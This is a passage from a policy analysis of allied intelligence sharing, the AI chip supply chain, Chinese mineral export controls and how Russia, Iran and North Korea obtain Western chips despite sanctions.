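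If B's model instead finds 95% of launchers, its failure to detect one multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053, and the chance that a launcher is present falls to 32%. The commander should then reach the opposite conclusion, even though the two reports haven't changed.

Without the error rates, the commander can only guess which country to believe. The rates also have to come from tests on similar terrain, and the calculation assumes that the two models err independently. Lynch thinks the next three years will determine whether NATO agrees in time on how members document their models. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that NATO cannot enforce AI standards on its members.

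### When sharing stops

An ally can also stop sharing for political reasons. In 1985 the United States cut off much of its military intelligence to New Zealand, which had refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Signals intelligence continued to flow through Five Eyes, an older and more deeply integrated partnership that proved more durable than ordinary intelligence sharing.

The most important recent interruption concerned Ukraine, which belongs to neither Five Eyes nor NATO. After President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky at the White House, the United States suspended military aid and then, in the first week of March 2025, intelligence sharing. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian users' access to a service that provided Maxar's images. Defense One reported that Washington also stopped allies from passing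 American intelligence to Ukraine. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

The ban on passing on American material extended American control to allied reports that relied partly on American intercepts, which could not go to Kyiv without American consent. Britain could still give Ukraine whatever it had collected itself, and France said it was continuing to share its own intelligence.

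Ukraine lost ground during the pause, mainly in Russia's Kursk region, and Russian forces retook the town of Sudzha there just after sharing resumed. Time magazine quoted an unnamed Ukrainian officer who blamed the pause for hundreds of deaths. The pause probably made it harder for Ukraine to detect Russian movements and aim long-range weapons. But Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road into Kursk for weeks, and American arms deliveries had stopped as well, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to missing intelligence. The pause does prove that Washington can withdraw intelligence within days.

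Reuters reported in November 2025 that Washington had used the same pressure again, threatening to cut intelligence and weapons if Ukraine did not accept an American peace plan. In January 2026, President Macron claimed that France supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, which had come overwhelmingly from America a year earlier. He did not explain how he had calculated this, and a share of reports would not show whether France could replace American warnings of missile launches. Still, the pause gave Europeans a strong reason to build alternatives.

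Both the United States and its allies limit what they share. CBS News reported that in July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, barred American agencies from sharing information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks even with the Five Eyes partners. That October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they gave the United States. They cited the risk that American politicians would misuse intelligence and said they now judged more requests case by case.

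In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American attacks on them were illegal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the story false. If it was accurate, Britain withheld one kind of information and continued the rest of the partnership. Selective withholding of this kind is a more likely danger for the United States than a sudden break, and harder to notice, because an agency can't easily tell what an ally has decided not to send.

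### Trust in 2026

European governments have reacted differently to the same doubts. In 2026 France and Germany promised to develop a European alternative to Palantir's military software, starting from a French system called Arcadia. Both countries' domestic intelligence agencies had already chosen the French company ChapsVision over Palantir, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. According to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, Berlin also worries that Arcadia would replace one dependence with another, because all of its technology comes from French companies.

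Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Countries closer to Russia may reasonably care more about having a working system now than about who controls it in ten years.

German forces use what NATO and other members produce with Maven, but Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads Germany's cyber service, finds it hard to imagine giving a private American company access to the country's national databases, according to Digital Today. If many members withheld such access, few would contribute their best data to the intelligence they all share.

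Palantir says that neither it nor the American government can switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). NATO officials add that the data and software are on NATO's own servers. Hosting them there protects NATO from a sudden loss like the one that followed the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, because an installed program would keep running. But NATO would still need Palantir for security updates and repairs, and Washington could forbid the company to supply them. The software would then get worse over months. If Washington withheld satellite images, it would also hurt NATO immediately, whoever owned the servers.

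### What China and Russia share

China and Russia have no public agreement that resembles UKUSA or NATO's standards, though secret arrangements may exist. They hold joint naval exercises and have flown joint bomber patrols since 2019. That year President Putin said Russia was helping China build a missile early-warning system. They have also agreed to host ground stations for each other's satellite navigation systems.

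The best-documented cases of intelligence support involve Chinese companies. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety China, a satellite company, for supplying radar images of Ukraine that helped the Wagner mercenary group. In October 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official said that China was giving Russia satellite intelligence for missile strikes, which the Kremlin denied. Ukraine has an interest in making the accusation and published too little evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

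Mistrust limits what Russia and China are likely to exchange. In an internal document obtained by The New York Times, a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, called China "the enemy" and warned that Chinese agents were trying to recruit Russian officials and obtain military technology. Western allies spy on one another too, so suspicion alone doesn't rule out cooperation. But opening raw databases to each other or placing staff in each other's agencies, as the Five Eyes partners do, would require much more trust than selling satellite pictures.

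China and Russia may be able to benefit significantly without such a close partnership. Russia has years of recordings of Western weapons and Ukrainian drones in combat, which China can't collect itself. China has more satellites, more AI developers and far more computing power than Russia. A single transfer of Russian combat data could help Chinese developers train military models without requiring common standards or a permanent network.

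## How secure America's own chip supply is

American companies design the chips behind the country's lead in AI but rely on allies to make them. Factories in Taiwan make and package nearly all of them, using memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. Those factories also need minerals that China refines. If one of these supplies failed, the United States would keep the computing power it had already installed but would struggle to add more.

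### One chip and its suppliers

Nvidia's B200, a chip from its Blackwell generation, passes through at least six countries:

1. Design: Nvidia's engineers, most of them in California, draw the circuits with American software.
2. Silicon: Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers.
3. Printing: TSMC makes the two logic dies, mostly in Tainan in southern Taiwan. It prints the finest layers with EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In each machine a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light, and German mirrors focus it.
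4. Memory: SK Hynix has nearly 60% of the HBM market, and Samsung and Micron have roughly 20% each.
5. Packaging: TSMC joins the dies and the memory with a process called CoWoS, mostly in Taiwan.
6. Assembly: Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn build the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States.

The memory shares come from IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which also puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity at almost 90%. Micron is an American company, but it makes most of its memory dies in Taiwan and Japan. A crisis around Taiwan would therefore cut the supply of American memory as well as TSMC's processors.

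The B200 contains hardly any rare earths, a group of 17 metals, but chip factories depend on them more. Yttrium oxide lines the chambers of etching machines, because the plasma inside would eat away bare metal, and cerium oxide polishes wafers. Other Chinese minerals go into the equipment around the chip, such as gallium in power supplies and germanium in optical fibre. China does about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its refining, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that The Wire China cites.

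### What Arizona can make

Since late 2024, TSMC has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume at its first Arizona factory. Its yields there are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The factory makes logic dies for Blackwell chips.

By a rough estimate, TSMC's Arizona factory could supply dies for 4.8 million B200s a year. TSMC planned the factory in 2020 to process 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the B200's size, and each B200 uses two. If two-thirds of the dies work, each wafer yields enough for 20 B200s. For comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026.

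Apple is the largest customer of TSMC's Arizona factory. It expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If all were phone processors, at about 500 working chips per wafer, they would take 200,000 of the factory's 240,000 wafers a year. Some are smaller chips for watches, so the true share is probably lower. In an emergency, the United States could give up some phones to make more AI chips.

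Packaging is a bigger gap. In 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC was sending its first Arizona dies for Apple, Nvidia and AMD to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC did not begin early construction of its own advanced-packaging plant in Arizona until 2026. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia had arranged for Amkor and SPIL to package and test chips in the state, but Amkor did not expect to start production at its new plant there until early 2028. Until such plants open, Blackwell dies made in America may still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging before use.

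TSMC also can't yet make Nvidia's newest chips in Arizona. The Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC aims to run in volume at its second Arizona factory in the second half of 2027, almost five years after it began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan. The building was completed in 2025, but TSMC still had to install the machines. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the equipment would start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and at the third factory in September 2027. TSMC plans to start 2-nanometre production at the third factory by the end of the decade.

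On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona factory but gave no production date. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) lists A14, an even newer process, among those TSMC plans for the site. At the ceremony, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), that sum will pay for 12 chipmaking and packaging plants.

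TSMC says about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once it finishes the factories it has announced. Most of the rest would be in Taiwan, where it is also expanding. TrendForce (2026) reported in April that TSMC would open another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027. In October, Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) described plans for one more in 2028.

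### The memory shortage and the H200

By March 2026 all three big HBM makers had sold their entire 2026 output. Micron had said in December that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' memory demand. HBM worsens the shortage of ordinary memory because each gigabyte takes about three times as much wafer space. Nvidia reportedly dropped its plans to release new gaming processors in 2026, which would make 2026 the first year without one in nearly 30 years. American PC makers started considering ordinary memory from China's CXMT. SK Hynix and Micron are building new HBM factories, but neither expects them to reach mass production before 2027.

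This shortage matters for the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, because exporters must show that the sales won't reduce American supply. The January 2026 rule doesn't include a test for this. IFP proposed one in March and reached different answers for chips in stock and chips not yet made.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling chips already in stock to China harms American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the price of renting an H200 rose over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, so companies still wanted to use them. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, while online prices in America were $30,000 to $34,000. Some American companies might have bought the stock at the Chinese price, although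 others reportedly already paid less than $20,000. Only Nvidia's private sales records could show whether American buyers were harmed.

For newly made chips, IFP concluded that sales to China would almost certainly take supply from Americans. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory stack. TSMC's processes for the H200 and for newer chips also share 85% to 90% of their equipment, and demand for its 3-nanometre capacity was about three times what it could supply. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. For each H200 it makes for China, Nvidia therefore gives up 1.7 times as much computing power for American customers:

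0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Nvidia's actions in early 2026 are the best evidence for this trade-off. It had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, then reportedly stopped and used the capacity for its Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports.

The figure of 1.7 is an upper estimate, as IFP acknowledges, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase their output. It also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. If logic dies were scarcer, each H200 would displace only half a B200, since the H200 has one large die and the B200 has two. America would then lose about 1.1 times what China gained. Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s for China, which eases the pressure on TSMC's packaging lines.

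Nvidia's sales to China have been too small to affect America's chip supply much. In the quarter it reported in November, Nvidia sold China at most 96,000 Hopper chips. Even if all of them were newly made, they would have displaced at most 72,000 B200s, or 0.7% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. IFP calculated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s. At that volume the loss would be about 7%, enough for American AI companies to notice.

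### China's minerals and technology

In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It added broader controls on rare earths in 2025, in April and again in October. By early December 2026 it had suspended some of these measures but not others:

| Chinese control | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users | In force |
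| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Controls of October 2025 on five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of its gallium ban by two months on 24 November 2026, three days before it was due to end, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users remains. The ministry had already extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare earth controls in a similar way, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension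 of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

China's October 2025 controls also covered products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. The United States has long used the same method for chips, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. A German magnet factory could need a Chinese licence, just as TSMC can need an American one.

The licences still in force have hurt American buyers despite the truce. American buyers received 56 tonnes of Chinese rare-earth metals and compounds in the ten months to February 2026, down from 792 tonnes in the same months a year earlier (Silverado, 2026). In November a CSIS analysis put American rare-earth imports almost 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that European imports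 have recovered, which suggests that Beijing can favour some countries over others.

Beyond the problem of formal rules, some Chinese suppliers told American customers that they would not ship at all because they feared Beijing's reaction, according to *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Smith, 2026).

Yttrium is probably the rare earth most closely linked to chipmaking. Shortages briefly stopped production at some American aerospace suppliers. Chinese yttrium exports to Japan, a major producer of chipmaking machines, were near zero in May 2026, according to Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026). Bleeker's *Japan is Just “Months” Away From Running Out* (2026) reported in October that Japan had only months of supply left. None of these sources describes a chip factory having to stop production. Chipmakers use small amounts and can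 outbid most other buyers, so they should be among the last to run out.

Mineral bans can be evaded, much as chip controls can. Reuters found in 2025 that large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite China's ban. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, a tiny share of its output. Replacing the supply would still take years, because China makes about 98% of the world's raw gallium.

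The truce is the clearest sign that Beijing's leverage works. In return for China delaying its October 2025 mineral controls, Washington lowered tariffs and postponed an expansion of its trade blacklist that would have affected thousands of Chinese companies. The postponement was a concession on export controls, but Washington still introduced its November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad during the truce.

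China may also restrict exports of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source releases. The United States doesn't need Chinese AI technology to make chips, so these controls would give Beijing less leverage than minerals do. American companies that run Chinese open-weight models could keep the versions they have already downloaded, but Beijing could delay or refuse permission for new ones.

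### What the Shenzhen summit left open

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. Both praised their relationship but announced no settlement on chips or minerals. China's official summary did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day.

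The truce dates from a summit in South Korea in 2025. Trump and Xi extended it to 10 January 2027 at a meeting in Washington in September 2026. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, adds that at earlier meetings that year they planned to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade and agreed to communicate better about AI risks. Observers expected them to discuss another extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

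Short extensions suit Beijing because they let it maintain its threat. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to carry out its promises step by step instead of all at once. China has also promised to retaliate against new chip restrictions. Before the summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) mentioned three export bills. If they become law in January, when both suspensions are due to end, Beijing will have an obvious way to respond.

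### Where the controls need allies

Washington can stop Nvidia from selling a chip, but it needs other governments to keep China from getting the means to make one. Each ally controls a different part of the supply:

- The Netherlands has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for the better immersion machines. Without its cooperation, SMIC could escape its most serious limitation.
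- Japan makes etching, coating and cleaning machines, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced printing. In 2023 it put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence.
- South Korea makes most of the world's HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China, and since the start of 2026 they have needed yearly American approval to send equipment to them.
- Taiwan supervises TSMC. In 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that need export licences, after TSMC had made millions of dies that ended up in Huawei's chips.

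The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act without allied consent. For example, ASML's EUV light sources come from San Diego, so the United States can claim authority over the finished machines. But when Washington widened the rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because it preferred to rely on those countries' own controls. Allied officials know where Dutch and Japanese machines are, and they can inspect their own companies. Applying the rule to those companies anyway would also give them a reason to design their products without American parts, as Thales did with satellites.

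Allies lose from this cooperation, and China can add to their losses. In October 2025, days after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European carmakers soon ran short of its simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November. In January 2026, China restricted dual-use exports to Japan, and shipments of controlled rare earths then fell sharply. Neither dispute was mainly about AI chips, but both showed allied governments that a dispute with China can disrupt their industries' supplies.

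### If China blockaded Taiwan

A blockade could stop TSMC's factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. It generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas but stores only about eleven days' supply of gas. TSMC uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity. Its factories also need regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts from abroad.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 how much each economy would lose in the first year:

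| Economy | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| World | 5% | 10.2% |

Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg's figure is much higher, at 5% of world output, or about $5 trillion, partly because Rhodium left out sanctions and any military response. Both figures depend on guesses about how governments would react. Under both estimates, China would suffer badly, since it would lose Taiwanese chips and much of its foreign trade.

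Some critics argue that the chip controls make a blockade of Taiwan more likely. If China can't buy TSMC's best AI chips, they reason, it loses less when TSMC's factories stop, while America loses its main source of those chips. The controls do reduce China's losses, but AI chips are a small part of what it would lose. Chinese factories also use many ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls don't cover.

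A blockade would harm American AI more by stopping the growth in computing power that developers are counting on than by narrowing the country's lead over China. About 14 million H100 equivalents were in the United States and 2 million in China, based on Epoch AI's shares of a world total of 20 million. If America received no new chips for a year while Huawei added 880,000 H100 equivalents, its expected output for 2026, America would go from having about seven times as much computing power as China to about five times as much. Huawei might produce less, because its stockpile of foreign memory is running out.

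### Power and places to put the chips

Chips are useless without electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in storage because it lacked finished buildings with power to plug them into. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, but a new high-voltage line often takes much longer. China builds power stations and lines faster, so a shortage of electricity is less likely to hold it back than a shortage of chips.

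Local opposition to data centres is also growing. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to CNBC, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents blame the sites for higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can move to another county or state, so these votes are more likely to delay projects and raise their cost than to stop American computing power from growing. The votes could also push more computing power abroad, where the United States has less control over who uses the chips.

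## How Russia, Iran and North Korea get chips

American export controls also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which train few large models and none at the frontier. These states need chips mainly for missiles, drones and radars. Most of the chips cost a few dollars or less, and distributors sell them by the million for cars, washing machines and factory equipment. Russia is the best test of whether controls can keep such parts from an army, because investigators can take apart the Russian weapons that land in Ukraine.

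### The common list and the way round it

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several partners banned exports of many electronics to Russia. They then agreed on a Common High Priority List of the 50 kinds of goods that Russian arms makers want most. The top tier is integrated circuits. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation parts, simpler electronics, bearings and optics, and the machines that make or test electronics. The list uses the six-digit codes found on customs forms everywhere, so BIS can ask any exporter or shipper to look out for them. But the codes are so broad that a processor for a missile has the same code as a processor for a dishwasher.

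Russia typically gets parts through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey or Central Asia, who buy them from distributors and send them on. The UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) is available in Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek, Mandarin and Turkish, which suggests where officials expect this to happen. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, has identified 6,000 companies that trade with sanctioned Russian arms makers, about 4,000 of them in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*.

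Some suppliers hardly hide their dealings with Russian arms makers. For Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), a journalist posed as a Russian military contractor and approached Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite-navigation antennas. Harxon admitted working with the Russian factory that builds Geran drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, and let the journalist order a large batch through a shell company. It exports the antennas as farm equipment because China's rules forbid selling such goods to military users.

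### What investigators find in the wreckage

*Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign electronic component, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, has since built a larger public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, which listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons on 13 November 2026.

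American brands still dominate some of the most important Russian systems. Kometa, a module that protects satellite navigation from jamming, contains 37 foreign parts, 28 of them American (Militarnyi, *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA*, 2026). In the Iskander ballistic missile, 78% of the navigation microelectronics are of US origin (B4Ukraine, *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*).

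These counts show that the parts arrive, but not how many or how hard they were to get. The database grows whenever HUR takes apart another weapon, so a rising total doesn't mean that imports are rising. An "American" chip may have come from a factory in Malaysia, and Russia may have bought it before 2022. HUR also publishes the lists partly to press Ukraine's allies for stricter enforcement.

A part released after the ban is better evidence that Russia still gets foreign chips than an older part, which could have been stockpiled. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, reported an Nvidia Jetson computer among 35 electronic components it had identified in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026). Nvidia released that version of the Jetson a year after closing its Russian offices (OODA Loop,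 *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*).

A drone carrying a Jetson, Nvidia's module for robots, can look for targets by itself, so jamming its radio link is less likely to stop it. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency, HUR, found a Jetson beside an infrared camera in a new Shahed shot down in June 2025 (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). Another Russian drone, the V2U, carries a Jetson inside a Chinese mini-PC. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249.

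Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells Jetson modules to students, developers and start-ups, and would cut off any distributor that broke the rules (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). Even if Nvidia means this, it can't do much about second-hand modules.

The quantities are small enough to hide easily. A year's supply of the German transistors in Russia's Geran-2 drones would fit in a van. DW reports that each drone has between 8 and 12 of them in its control system, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said in 2025 that Russia aimed to build 40,000 of the drones a year. That would take at most 480,000 transistors, which would weigh about half a tonne if each weighed a gram.

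### What the customs data show

GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, found that the world's exports of listed goods to Russia, adjusted for inflation, fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. They were still a third below the pre-war level, while Russian arms factories needed far more parts. Exports of goods in the two most sensitive tiers kept falling in 2023.

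*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) study that follows the trade into 2025, found that Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Russia seems to have anticipated the ban, as its purchases of top-tier chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Hong Kong has since become the largest source of those chips, but it sells Russia less than Dutch suppliers alone once did. Russia replaced bearings and optics more easily, through Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

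China's share of Russia's imports of the listed goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to the July edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). Hong Kong took over the Western share of processor imports, which suggests that many of the processors are still Western chips, now shipped through Hong Kong.

All these figures probably exaggerate the fall. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so researchers have to add up the sales to Russia that other countries report. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing, and countries under American pressure have a reason to leave some sales out.

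The prices Russia pays also rose. KSE compared them with what other buyers pay, and *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, tracked them over time. The Moscow Times (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* report the Finnish study's figures.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| What Russia pays China, against what China's other customers pay, 2025 (KSE) | About 300% more |
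| What Russia pays all its suppliers, against the world price, for most of the war (KSE) | Less than 50% more |
| Rise in Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021 to 2024 (Bank of Finland) | 87% for Russia, 9% for others |
| Rise in Turkish prices to Russia for sanctioned goods, relative to other exports (Bank of Finland) | 25% to 55% |

KSE's two figures compare Russia's prices with different baselines, so they are compatible even though China supplies most of the goods. Suppose a part costs $1 in China and $3 on the world market. If Russia pays China $4, it pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also gets some of its highest-value goods from other countries at a small premium or even a discount. It was already paying China extra in 2021, so the controls don't explain the whole premium on Chinese goods.

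Higher prices can also hide a fall in the quantity of goods traded. In 2024 Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but got 13% fewer, so the price had roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0). Most of the extra money probably goes to the sellers as profit. *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), from the French economic research centre CEPII, attributes the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters taking larger margins.

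### How well Washington enforces the rules

BIS checks on foreign buyers by visiting them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reviewed 676 of these visits related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officials were satisfied in 544 cases, found problems in 38, and couldn't complete the check in 94. Across all destinations, BIS checks less than 1% of exports a year.

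The low rate matters more because BIS did not choose its targets well. The auditors found staff searching through millions of shipping records by hand, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the agency's main guide to choosing targets. BIS also left 15 of the 94 unverified buyers off its watch list and took nearly two years to add another. It had closed 7 of the 290 cases it had opened, though such cases normally take four or five years.

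Democratic staff of the Senate investigations subcommittee called enforcement "inadequate at every level" and blamed the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) tiny budget and nearly two-decade-old technology, according to NBC News' *U.S. tech continues to power Russian weapons despite export controls*. They also found that exports by four large American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, Newsday reports. BIS has grown only from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the GAO.

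Threatening banks may work better than inspecting buyers, because a bank that loses access to dollars loses far more than it could earn from a Russian customer. India's exports of listed electronics to Russia rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues link the fall to a letter the US Treasury reportedly sent Indian banks that July, warning them about such transactions.

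### Damage to Russia, and continued output

Russia imported $8.2 billion of critical goods in 2023, which the Commerce Department estimates was $5 billion less than it probably wanted. That shortfall is large relative to the imports, but it is only about 3% of the $149 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates Russia spent on its military in 2024. Russia could therefore afford to pay more for the parts it needed most.

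The controls have hurt Russia most where it needs advanced chips of its own design. The S-400 air-defence system uses a Russian computer called Elbrus-90micro to process radar data and track targets. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) explains that the latest processor in this family needs a 28-nanometre process, while the best Russian factory can manage only 90 nanometres, a process Intel was using in 2004. TSMC probably made the processors until 2022, when it reportedly dropped the designer as a customer. The designer then fell behind on a state defence order, and the government put another company in charge of it.

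Court records describe a similar case in which a supplier failed to deliver a sonar for two new corvettes because it couldn't get banned components, and the "domestic" replacements turned out to contain foreign chips (Euromaidan Press, *Sanctions hit harder than bombs*, 2025). *The Russian arms industry and sanctions* (Facon, 2026) reports that the industry has rising costs, some worse parts and disrupted planning, but has found ways round the sanctions.

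Russian drone production has grown enormously. HUR said Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*. The figure includes the cheap Gerbera, which Russia often uses as a decoy. Russia might have built more drones, or better ones, without the controls. But the controls clearly haven't stopped a determined state from mass-producing a weapon that needs only common parts. They have made Russia depend on China, which, unlike Washington, could cut off the supply.

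### Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have been under embargo far longer than Russia and still get Western chips. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined more than 500 components from Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine, and reported in November 2022 that American companies had made 82% of the components. Iran can make some of the electronics itself. The Shahed with the Jetson also had an improved Iranian satellite-navigation system, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136*.

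The same group documented a North Korean ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. It had more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies. Date codes on the parts showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. So within ten months, North Korea had obtained recent foreign parts, finished the missile and delivered it to Russia, although its weapons programmes had been under UN sanctions since 2006.

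A country can benefit from AI without a large stock of AI chips. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. Their pay helps fund the North Korean state. Only the company that runs the model can stop this kind of use, as with the Chinese hackers who used Claude.

### Russia's AI computing power

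Russia has little AI computing power, though public figures are incomplete. The country's tenth-ranked supercomputer, at HSE University in Moscow, runs at 3.5 petaflops. About 50 H100s would match it at 64-bit arithmetic, which such rankings use. Chervonenkis, which the internet company Yandex built in 2021, has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100s, equivalent to about 500 H100s.

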